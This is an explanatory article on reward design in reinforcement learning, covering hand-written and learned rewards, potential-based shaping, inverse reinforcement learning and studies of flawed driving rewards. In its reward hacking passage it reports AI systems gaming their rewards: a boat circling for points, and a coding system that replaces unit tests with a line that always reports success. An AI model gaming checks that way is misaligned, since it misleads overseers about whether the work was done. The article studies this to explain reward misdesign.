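# Reward functions learned from human teachers and reward functions written by hand

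## What is a reward function, and what does it mean to learn one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to increase the total of those numbers. Researchers have trained robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. It matters where the numbers come from, because the algorithm takes them as given, and if they favour the wrong behaviour, training makes the system better at that behaviour.

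Broadly, a reward function is either hand-designed or learned. An engineer writes a hand-designed reward as a formula or program and adjusts it by hand. A learned reward is one that an algorithm fits to demonstrations and judgements that people supply. These people are called teachers, even if they don't mean to teach anything. For example, a driver whose trip ends up in a map company's records counts as a teacher.

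### A robot in a field

Suppose a robot has to cross a field of grass and bushes. Its state, or situation, is the square of ground it stands on. Its actions are to move to a neighbouring square or to stay put. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance, such as going east nine times in ten. Each crossing produces a trajectory, the sequence of squares and moves from start to finish.

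After every action the robot receives a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory, often with later rewards counted less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \cdots$$

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, every reward has full weight, and if γ is 0.9, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth. Because the policy or the ground can make the return random, the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return.

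In route planning, people usually reverse the sign and minimize the total of a cost function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the return corresponds to utility in utility theory and, less exactly, to fitness in evolutionary algorithms.

Suppose the engineer assigns a reward of −1 to each step onto grass and −2 to each step onto a bush. Waiting also gets −1, because otherwise the plan with the highest total reward would be never to set out. The straight route is ten squares long, with three of grass, then four of bushes, then three of grass. The route around the thicket is sixteen squares long, all grass.

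| Cost of a bush | Discount factor | Straight through | Way round | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 16 | through |
| 3 | 1 | 18 | 16 | round |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.1 | round |

Raising the bush penalty from 2 to 3 makes the robot go round the thicket. Without discounting, the robot's preferred route changes at 2.5. Multiplying every penalty by ten would not change the route, because only the ratio of bush to grass matters. In the last row, the ground penalties are the same as in the first, but the robot goes round because discounting reduces the weight of the later steps in a long detour. The discount factor is therefore part of what the engineer specifies, even though it looks like a technical setting.

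### Intention, task metric and reward

The owner of such a robot wants it to get across reasonably soon, in working order, and probably without crushing whatever nests in the bushes. To judge the robot, the owner might count how many of a hundred test crossings it finishes within five minutes and without needing repairs afterwards. That count is the task metric, and it already falls short of the owner's intention because it leaves out the nests. The reward used in training is different from both. It is a short list of penalties for types of ground, such as 3 for bushes, which no owner wants for their own sake.

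The owner may also care about things the robot has no sensor for, such as the nests. In the formal setup of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), the designer may likewise observe more than the learning agent does.

A definition in *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, keeps the pieces apart. The designer states an instruction I. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and returns a policy. A score function S then compares the policy's behaviour with the instruction. The best reward function is the one for which the score comes out highest:

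$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R} \; S(L(E,R),\, I)$$

In this formula, the reward is only an input to training. A reward function is good if training on it produces behaviour that scores well, regardless of the function's form. The documentation template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly separates the goal from the reward. Designers describe the goal in words, then list the metrics in the reward, then those they use for tuning but not in the reward. They also list "oversight metrics", such as differences in performance between demographic groups, and explain why the reward excludes them.

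Even when the owner has a clear task metric, training on it directly can be difficult because such metrics tend to be sparse. A reward of 1 for a successful crossing and 0 for everything else gives no information until the first success, and a robot that begins with random moves may need thousands of attempts to get there. A dense reward gives some signal at nearly every step, for instance a small bonus for each square nearer the far side. Adding such bonuses to speed up learning is called reward shaping. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes replacing a sparse metric with a dense reward as ordinary practice.

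*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows that a learner can score higher on a task metric when its reward differs from that metric. In the experiment, a simulated creature lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, the task metric here, rises by one for each time step it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the creature cannot eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let the creature learn under each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many produced more fitness than any reward based on fitness alone. The best gave 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. The extra penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty while hungry was close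 to the only size that worked well. When a function rewarded quenched thirst too much, the creature drank enough but ate too little.

So a gap between metric and reward is not a mistake in itself. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that when an agent is limited, its designer can gain by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. The argument depends on the agent being limited, because a learner with unlimited time and computing power could score no higher on the metric than by maximising it.

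The gap becomes harmful when the behaviour with the highest return is not the behaviour anyone wanted. Reward hacking is scoring highly on a reward function while failing to do what its makers intended. Suppose the engineer gives the robot 5 points for each step towards the far side and deducts nothing for a step back. The robot still loses 1 point for each step on grass, so it can gain 3 points per round trip by shuttling between two grass squares, without ever reaching the far side. Deducting 5 points for each step back would close this loophole, because the bonuses and deductions would then add up to the same total on every completed crossing. Knox and colleagues describe the same kind of loop, and object that calling it "hacking" blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. The forum post *Reward Function Design* mentions a software case that looks less innocent. A coding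 system earns points when its program passes unit tests, the small checks that programmers write to catch errors, and it can collect the points by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

### What the teacher supplies and what the engineer keeps

Now suppose the engineer doesn't know what penalty to give a bush, and asks someone who knows the field to drive the robot by remote control. The driver goes around the thicket. If the driver is choosing the route with the smallest total penalty, with no discounting, the penalty for a bush must be more than 2.5 times the penalty for a square of grass. Further on, the driver pushes through a hedge one bush thick rather than take a route around it that is eight squares longer, so the penalty for a bush must be less than 9 times that for grass. More drives would narrow this range. Fitting algorithms do this for many weights at once,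 and they allow for drivers who are sometimes careless.

The engineer has still decided a lot. They chose to describe the ground only as grass or bush, with no entry for slope, mud or nests, and assumed that a route's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for its squares. If the driver went round the thicket to spare a nest, the algorithm cannot record that reason, and instead assigns a higher penalty to bushes everywhere.

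Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this division of labour into their method. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \cdots + w_k f_k(s)$$

People choose the features f, which are measurable properties of the situation s, and the algorithm finds the weights w from demonstrations. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) shows that this also works at a very large scale. It describes each stretch of road by features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and type, and fits the weights to trips that users recorded while navigating. Its baselines include a hand-designed reward made of travel time plus penalties. Both that reward and the simplest learned one are linear, so whether a reward is learned depends on where its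 weights came from, not on its form.

The more elaborate rewards in the Google Maps work include a neural network, which can learn combinations of features that nobody listed. A network trained to serve as a reward function is called a reward model. It leaves fewer decisions to the engineer because more of the reward is fitted to data, but somebody still picks the inputs, the kind of network and the people whose choices it will fit.

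Learning a reward helps the algorithm in a field where the bushes grow elsewhere, because the penalty for hitting a bush still applies there. Copying what the driver does is often easier, but a copied route would be useless in the new field. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

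### Between written and learned

Written and learned rewards are the ends of a scale. A method's place on it depends roughly on how much people state outright about what is valuable and how much an algorithm has to infer.

| What people provide | What they state | What remains to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The whole function, weights included | Nothing |
| A written rubric | The criteria for a good output | How each criterion applies to a given output |
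| Ratings | A score for particular outputs | The rule behind the scores |
| Comparisons | Which of two behaviours is better | The rule, and by how much one is better |
| Demonstrations | Nothing about value | All the weights, from behaviour alone |

Reward functions written as code include the verifiable rewards common in training language models, where a fixed check, such as a test suite or a known answer, determines the score. A rubric is partly written by hand and partly learned. People write the criteria, but a language model grades the responses, and it learned what counts as "clear" or "polite" from its training data.

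Some methods combine handwriting and learning in a different way. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes reward functions by hand, and the algorithm treats them as evidence about the true reward, which may differ from all of them. In the field example, an engineer who settles on 3 because the robot then behaves well has shown only that 3 works in that field. Any other number above 2.5 would have worked too, and some of those would give different routes in the next field. Other methods rely only on learning but combine kinds of data. A 2019 system from the Stanford AI Lab begins with demonstrations, which carry much information but are often clumsy because people find robot arms hard to steer with a joystick. It then refines the estimate with comparisons, which people answer more accurately but which each carry little information.

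Even reward functions written by hand are often partly learned. Engineers commonly try a set of weights, watch what the system does, and change the weights until they like the result. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, quote two control engineers describing this process: "The real criterion of performance is judgment applied during the 'cut-and-try' procedure". An engineer who tunes weights this way is fitting a reward to human judgements, but slowly, with one teacher and usually no record of the data.

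### Origins

The same NASA report describes how work on the alternative began. Kalaba and Bellman had already published on working such problems backwards in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (1963). In 1964 Rudolf Kalman took up the problem of finding the criterion by which a given controller is optimal, which became known as inverse optimal control. He considered only simple linear systems, and some restriction was necessary because, if any criterion is allowed, any controller can be called optimal, even an unstable one. Obermayer and Muckler applied the idea to mathematical models of human operators, with inconclusive results. Ng and Russell brought the problem into reinforcement learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal and derives three algorithms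 for choosing among them. Learning from comparisons has a separate history, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces to two groups working independently in 2011. Paul Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks in 2017, and researchers later used the approach to train large language models, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

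Kalman's interest was scientific, but most people who learn rewards today do so for the practical reason that good weights are hard to find by hand. One question is how much work learning a reward saves, since teachers' time also costs money and someone still has to choose the inputs. Another is whether, even if engineers' time were free, a reward fitted to people would have any advantage over one that a patient engineer could have written.

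## Why is a good reward hard to write by hand?

A good reward is easy to write for some tasks. A program learning a board game can receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, so its average return is its probability of winning. A robot that has to reach a goal quickly can receive −1 for each step until it arrives, so its average return is the negative of its average travel time. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* recommends rewards like these because a person can tell what the return means.

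In both tasks only one outcome matters, and a computer can observe it directly. Driving is harder because many outcomes matter. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. An engineer has to find a way to measure each and decide how to weigh them against each other. Since much of a drive's value depends on how it ends, the engineer may also want to add smaller rewards along the way as hints.

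### Measures that stand in for the aim

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats but score points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that researchers trained on the game's score, assuming that a high score would go with a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the track, the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

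For this reward, the researchers used an existing score meant for human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race regardless of the score. The score could therefore rank those players reasonably well and still be a bad thing to maximise.

A more careful measure can fail in ways that are harder to notice. Knox and colleagues consider scoring a taxi by the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting out, though the researchers would much rather use the second. Counting only arrivals would give a drop-off one street short of the destination the same score as no trip at all. A better measure would depend on what the passenger plans to do on arrival. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by stopping short than someone going there for a snack,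 and the car is unlikely to have that information.

### The price of a crash

Even with good measurements, the engineer has to weigh them against each other, and they come in different units. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, and note that some conversions already exist. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. They knew of no one who had trained a driving system on a reward measured in money.

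They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving to see what researchers do instead. They studied ten closely, writing to the authors for missing details, and applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five shows a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
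| Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a style of driving, with no assurance that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; of the 8 of these studied closely, none discussed such an assurance |
| Preference order | A higher return for the trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | A higher return for driving than for staying parked, at a crash rate people would not accept | 9 of 9 failed |
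| Loopholes | Trained systems profit from unwanted behaviour | No drastic case; one racing car kept to the middle of the track when other lines were better |
| Missing outcomes | No term for something people care about | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that count the same harm | No tally |
| Trial and error | The designer changed the reward until the trained system behaved well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
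| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 failed |

The preference check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Consider the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, 2 for being entirely on the pavement and 2 for being entirely in the other lane. On a route of one kilometre, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane and crashes at the halfway point gets

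$$500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

The parked car gets 0. The designers would have needed to deduct at least 501 more points for the crash to make parking score at least as well. A completed trip gets 1,003, so the reward does rank success highest, but its crash penalty is too small, leaving the crash with about half the score of a completed trip.

Two of the nine rewards passed this check, and the risk check shows how narrowly. One of them is for crossing a road junction. It deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing in four seconds gets 0.8, a crash halfway gets −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit gets −1. If p is the chance of getting across safely, driving and waiting have equal average returns when

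$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1$$

which gives p ≈ 0.835. Training on this reward therefore favours driving over waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one attempt in six. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one collision every 0.11 km. The most cautious of the nine rewards puts the limit at about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

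The calculations behind these figures leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted future rewards in training, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. There is also a practical reason to keep crash penalties small, since an untrained policy crashes so often that a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. This gives the designer more to specify.

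Checking a reward takes judgement because someone has to choose which outcomes to compare. Comparing a crash with a parked car is easy because someone has already thought of that pair. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that driving is too complex for anyone to verify by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour, and it calls for automatic validation.

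### Bonuses for getting closer

Shaping bonuses can cause problems even when the original reward is right. The robot in the field, which gets a bonus of 5 points for each step towards the far side, can gain points by driving in circles as well as by going back and forth. For example, each lap of a two-by-two block of grass squares includes one step towards the far side, which earns the bonus again.

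| Move | Ground | Bonus for approaching only | Bonus with a matching deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | +5 | +5 |
| Sideways | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Back | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| Sideways | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole lap | −4 | +5 | 0 |

With the one-sided bonus, each lap earns a net 1 point, so without discounting or a time limit, enough laps will score more than any crossing. The matching deduction makes each lap lose 4 points, as it did before the engineer added anything.

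A shaping reward, which is an extra reward meant to guide learning, can change which behaviour earns the most reward overall. Randløv and Alstrøm reported an example in 1998, from a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). They rewarded the program for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around the starting point. DeepMind (2020) explains the behaviour of the CoastRunners boat similarly, treating the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy.

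Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general form for safe bonuses in 1999. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. In the field it could be −5 times the number of squares still to cross. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that adding F to a reward function leaves the best policies unchanged. Any policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it, and vice versa.

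When γ = 1, the bonuses round a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s₀ add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \cdots + [\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_{L-1})] = 0$$

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels. With discounting, the same cancellation works along any path of T steps, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show:

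$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T) = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, the total bonus for a finished episode is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy that finishes gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen's slides give the proof from the 1999 paper, which works with single actions. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

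Khabibullaev and Dandekar also report the converse of the theorem, that no other form of bonus can guarantee an unchanged best policy when the designer lacks further information about the environment and its rewards. Giving a bonus only once stops the robot from collecting it on every lap, but according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, it can still change which trajectory earns the most reward. The classical guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

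The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. According to Klassen's slides, learning becomes easy if Φ(s) equals the highest return obtainable from s, but a designer who knew that value for every state would have little need to train an agent. In practice, people guess the value, usually from distance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such guesses on small grids where an agent with a limited view had to find the one gap in a wall or in a line of lava. In 20 runs with a one-sided bonus, no agent learned the task. On the lava grid, a potential based on the length of the shortest open path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, and agents trained with it died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

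Those deaths follow from the formula. The straight-line potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava, because lava ends the episode. Halfway along, stepping into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has barely begun to learn cannot tell this from a single step.

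### How experts go about it

Booth and colleagues tested whether specialists, who know about these problems, write sound rewards for a small task. They first surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then ran experiments on a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where the creature cannot eat while thirsty. Episodes last 200 steps, and the task metric is again the number of steps without hunger. A reward function consists of only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

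The first experiments involved no human participants. The researchers trained a standard algorithm on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the task metric, then repeated the process with different discount factors. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One reward function produced an average of 232,055 well-fed steps over training with one algorithm and 107 with another. A designer who tunes a reward by watching a single algorithm may therefore overfit the reward to that algorithm, just as an overfitted statistical model matches its own data but fails on new data.

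Next, 30 people had an hour to train the best creature they could, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They came from four American research universities and had all studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. On average, they tried about four reward functions each. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric. This seems to be common, since 10 of the 11 participants in a later reward-tuning study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), also chose dense rewards over sparse ones.

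In this study, 22 of the 30 participants tried several rewards and settled on one that worked at least when food and water were close together. Fifteen of these 22 (68%) overfit, meaning they had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The study offered a $10 bonus for good results with the algorithm and settings participants submitted, so they had reason to tune their rewards to those.

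Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. The researchers computed the best policy for each reward with a planning method, so slow or unlucky learning cannot explain the failures. Most of the rewards (83%) were right when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were right when they were in opposite corners, even though the participants knew that the positions would vary.

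Participants spoke aloud as they worked, so Booth and colleagues could trace the failures to the way people reasoned. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them numbers in that order. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. A learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, so the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking of individual states looks sensible.

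A rough calculation shows that the creature can earn more by staying at the water than by travelling between water and food. Suppose the two are nine steps apart and a trip goes well. The creature walks to the food without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for about ten steps (10 × 1 = 10), then becomes thirsty and walks back both hungry and thirsty (9 × −1 = −9). That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while a creature that stays at the water collects 0.3 on nearly every step. A reward of 0 or less for being only hungry would remove the incentive to stay there, and one participant did warn against making that reward positive. Only 30% of participants said anything that showed they were thinking about how rewards add up.

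The evidence comes from one toy task and mostly from students. An engineer with weeks to work on the reward would presumably notice that the creature never eats. But the task had only four numbers to set and a known metric to check them against, while a reward for driving has more numbers to set and no such metric.

### People without training

People with no background in AI would probably do worse than the experts did. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways for such people to tell a robot what to do. Participants watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, stacking blocks or driving a passenger. They then wrote a goal, which was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and a reward, which was a table of points for taking an action while some fact was true. An answer was correct if it would lead to the behaviour in the video.

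| Version of the study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when facts stopped being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, without actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The researchers had expected goals to be easier. In the original version, people often listed facts that were true only midway, such as the robot holding the suitcase it later put down, and so asked for something impossible. Clearer videos removed most of the gap. Another 15 people predicted behaviour from a finished goal or reward, and were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. Writing a reward took longer, an average of 149 seconds compared with 82 for a goal, and most participants found goals easier to write.

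So people can work with reward functions without training, at least when the task is small. This does not show that they are better at it than the experts. The experts went wrong over a creature that could collect a small reward indefinitely, whereas the robots in these tasks could not get stuck in loops and nothing happened by chance. Participants also saw the exact behaviour they were to produce and had only six or seven facts to consider. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary for much the same reasons.

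In his lecture, Knox gives some advice for harder tasks but acknowledges that the field has no established best practices. The designer should choose a few outcomes that separate success from failure, add them up with weights, and adjust the weights until the reward ranks possible results as the designer would. Any shaping should go in a separate function, so that the designer can see whether the true return rises along with the shaped one. Someone who follows this advice spends much of the time deciding which of two outcomes is better and adjusting the weights to match, and Knox notes that an algorithm can take over adjusting the weights.

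## How is a reward learned from demonstrations?

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain a teacher's behaviour, usually recorded as a set of trajectories. The engineer still chooses the features and supplies a planner, a program that finds the best route for any given weights on those features. The algorithm runs the planner, compares its routes with the teacher's, adjusts the weights to bring the two closer, and repeats.

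### Copying actions instead

A more direct method, behavioural cloning, needs no reward. A program records what the teacher saw and did at each moment and fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. Dean Pomerleau used this method in 1989 to steer a vehicle from camera images.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains how a learned rule's mistakes tend to compound. If the rule errs in a small share ε of the situations the teacher met, the number of mistakes over a task of T steps can grow as T²ε rather than Tε. This is because a mistake takes the car somewhere the teacher never drove, where the rule has no examples and is more likely to err again. If ε is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, that means about 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. In a driving game, a cloned policy failed three or four times per lap, and more recordings of the teacher did not fix this.

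In a method called DAgger, the program drives, the teacher gives the right steering angle for each situation the program gets into, and the program retrains on all the data so far. These corrections reduced failures in the driving game to nearly zero. So compounding errors alone are not a reason to learn a reward, at least while the teacher is available to correct the program.

A better reason to learn a reward instead of cloning the teacher's moves is that distant goals require long plans. A cloned rule has to work out from the current view which move begins a good route to a goal kilometres away. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out in *Learning to Search* that even a very accurate predictor of single moves will probably produce a path that never reaches a distant goal. A planner already handles long sequences, so the system only has to learn the cost of crossing the terrain.

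Learned rewards also carry over to new destinations, as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* shows by counting parameters. In a network of 1,000 road segments with three possible turns at the end of each, one reward per turn would require 3,000 numbers. The same numbers would work for every trip, because a new destination changes only where the trip ends. A table of the turns to take would need 3,000 numbers for each of 1,000 destinations, or 3 million in all.

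*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) compares learning a reward from an expert's demonstrations with copying the expert, using a 128-by-128 grid with rewards hidden in a few of its 64 regions. The reward-learning algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the three copying methods needed. The test favoured learning a reward, because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the algorithm was given.

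### Raising and lowering costs

Suppose two routes connect the same two points in a field. Route A crosses 10 squares of grass, route B crosses 6 squares of bush, and the teacher takes A. The algorithm starts with a cost of 1 for every square, so its planner chooses B.

LEARCH, the algorithm in *Learning to Search*, compares the planner's route with the teacher's. It raises the cost of ground that only the planner's route crosses and lowers the cost of ground that only the teacher's route crosses. A standard regression method then fits a function of the terrain's features to these increases and decreases, so raising the cost of bushes on the planner's route also raises it for bushes elsewhere. The planner then runs again with the new costs. The function can be a neural network. Researchers used LEARCH on several robots, including Crusher, a large off-road vehicle.

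If the algorithm stopped as soon as the teacher's route had the lowest total cost, it would often stop too early. With grass at 1, a bush cost of 1.7 makes A cost only slightly less than B. During training, LEARCH therefore subtracts an amount from the cost of every square off the teacher's route. If that amount is 1, the six bushes must still cost more than 10 after 6 is subtracted from their total, so each has to cost more than 2.67. Ratliff and colleagues call the general framework maximum margin planning because the teacher's route must have a lower cost than the alternatives by a margin.

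### Matching the teacher's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng do not compare routes square by square. They count how much of each feature a policy meets on average, with later steps discounted. If μ₁ is the average count of the first feature, and so on, then a reward that is a weighted sum of features gives

$$\text{average return} = w_1\mu_1 + w_2\mu_2 + \cdots + w_k\mu_k$$

A learner whose counts equal the teacher's therefore earns the same return as the teacher under any weights, including the teacher's true weights, which nobody knows. If the counts are within a distance ε of the teacher's, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

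The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the teacher beats every policy so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights make the teacher better than every policy in the collection by more than ε. A person can then pick a policy from the collection, or the program can choose one at random at the start of each run. The number of demonstrations the guarantee requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

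Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a simulated highway, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The learned policies resembled all five, including a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and 0.234 for the nasty one. Abbeel and Ng say the weights generally make intuitive sense, but their guarantee covers only the policy's performance, not the accuracy of the weights.

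Matching counts becomes awkward when a teacher is inconsistent. A teacher who takes route A nine times in ten has average counts of 9 squares of grass and 0.6 of bush. Neither route has those counts, so only a mixture of routes can match them. With more than two routes, many mixtures may match, and Ratliff and colleagues object that these can produce very different behavior.

### Maximum entropy

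Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability over the routes as evenly as the teacher's counts allow. For a world without chance events, this gives each route the probability

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{-\text{cost of the route}}}{\text{sum of } e^{-\text{cost}} \text{ over all routes}}$$

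Two routes with the same cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. The algorithm then looks for the costs that make the teacher's routes as probable as possible. The update for each feature is simple:

$$\text{new cost} = \text{old cost} + \text{step size} \times (\text{expected count} - \text{demonstrated count})$$

The demonstrated count comes from the teacher's routes, and the expected count comes from the model's current probabilities. If the expected count for bush is higher than the demonstrated count, the algorithm lowers the reward for driving through bush.

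In the example, A costs 10 and B costs 6 at the start, so

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10}+e^{-6}} \approx 0.018$$

The model expects 0.018 × 10 = 0.18 squares of grass and 0.982 × 6 = 5.89 squares of bush. The teacher crossed 10 and 0. With a step size of 0.05, the new costs are

$$\text{grass: } 1 + 0.05\,(0.18 - 10) \approx 0.51 \qquad \text{bush: } 1 + 0.05\,(5.89 - 0) \approx 1.29$$

| | Before the update | After the update |
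|---|---|---|
| Cost of a grass square | 1 | 0.51 |
| Cost of a bush square | 1 | 1.29 |
| Total cost of route A | 10 | 5.1 |
| Total cost of route B | 6 | 7.8 |
| Probability of route A | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The next update is much smaller, because the model's expected number of grass squares is now 9.4. If the teacher always takes A, the updates shrink but never stop, since no finite costs give A a probability of exactly 1. So in practice, engineers add a penalty on large weights. If the teacher takes A nine times in ten, the costs settle at about 0.54 and 1.27, where the model also gives A a probability of 0.9.

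A real road network has far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts by working backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often a driver would reach each road. They fitted reward weights for 22 features of roads and turns to a fifth of the usable trips from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips. The predicted route matched the driver's for at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 47% for maximum margin planning and 43% for a planner that chose the fastest route by road speed.

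### Many rewards for one behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the teacher's. But the maximum entropy model, which gives equally good routes equal probability, rules this reward out in the example. With zero reward everywhere, the model would predict route A on half of all trips rather than nine in ten.

Other ambiguities are harder to remove. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential, the same kind of term a designer can safely add as a shaping bonus. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, under the usual models of the teacher, such ambiguity is harmless if the robot uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, but they also show that good behaviour is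 not guaranteed in a new environment.

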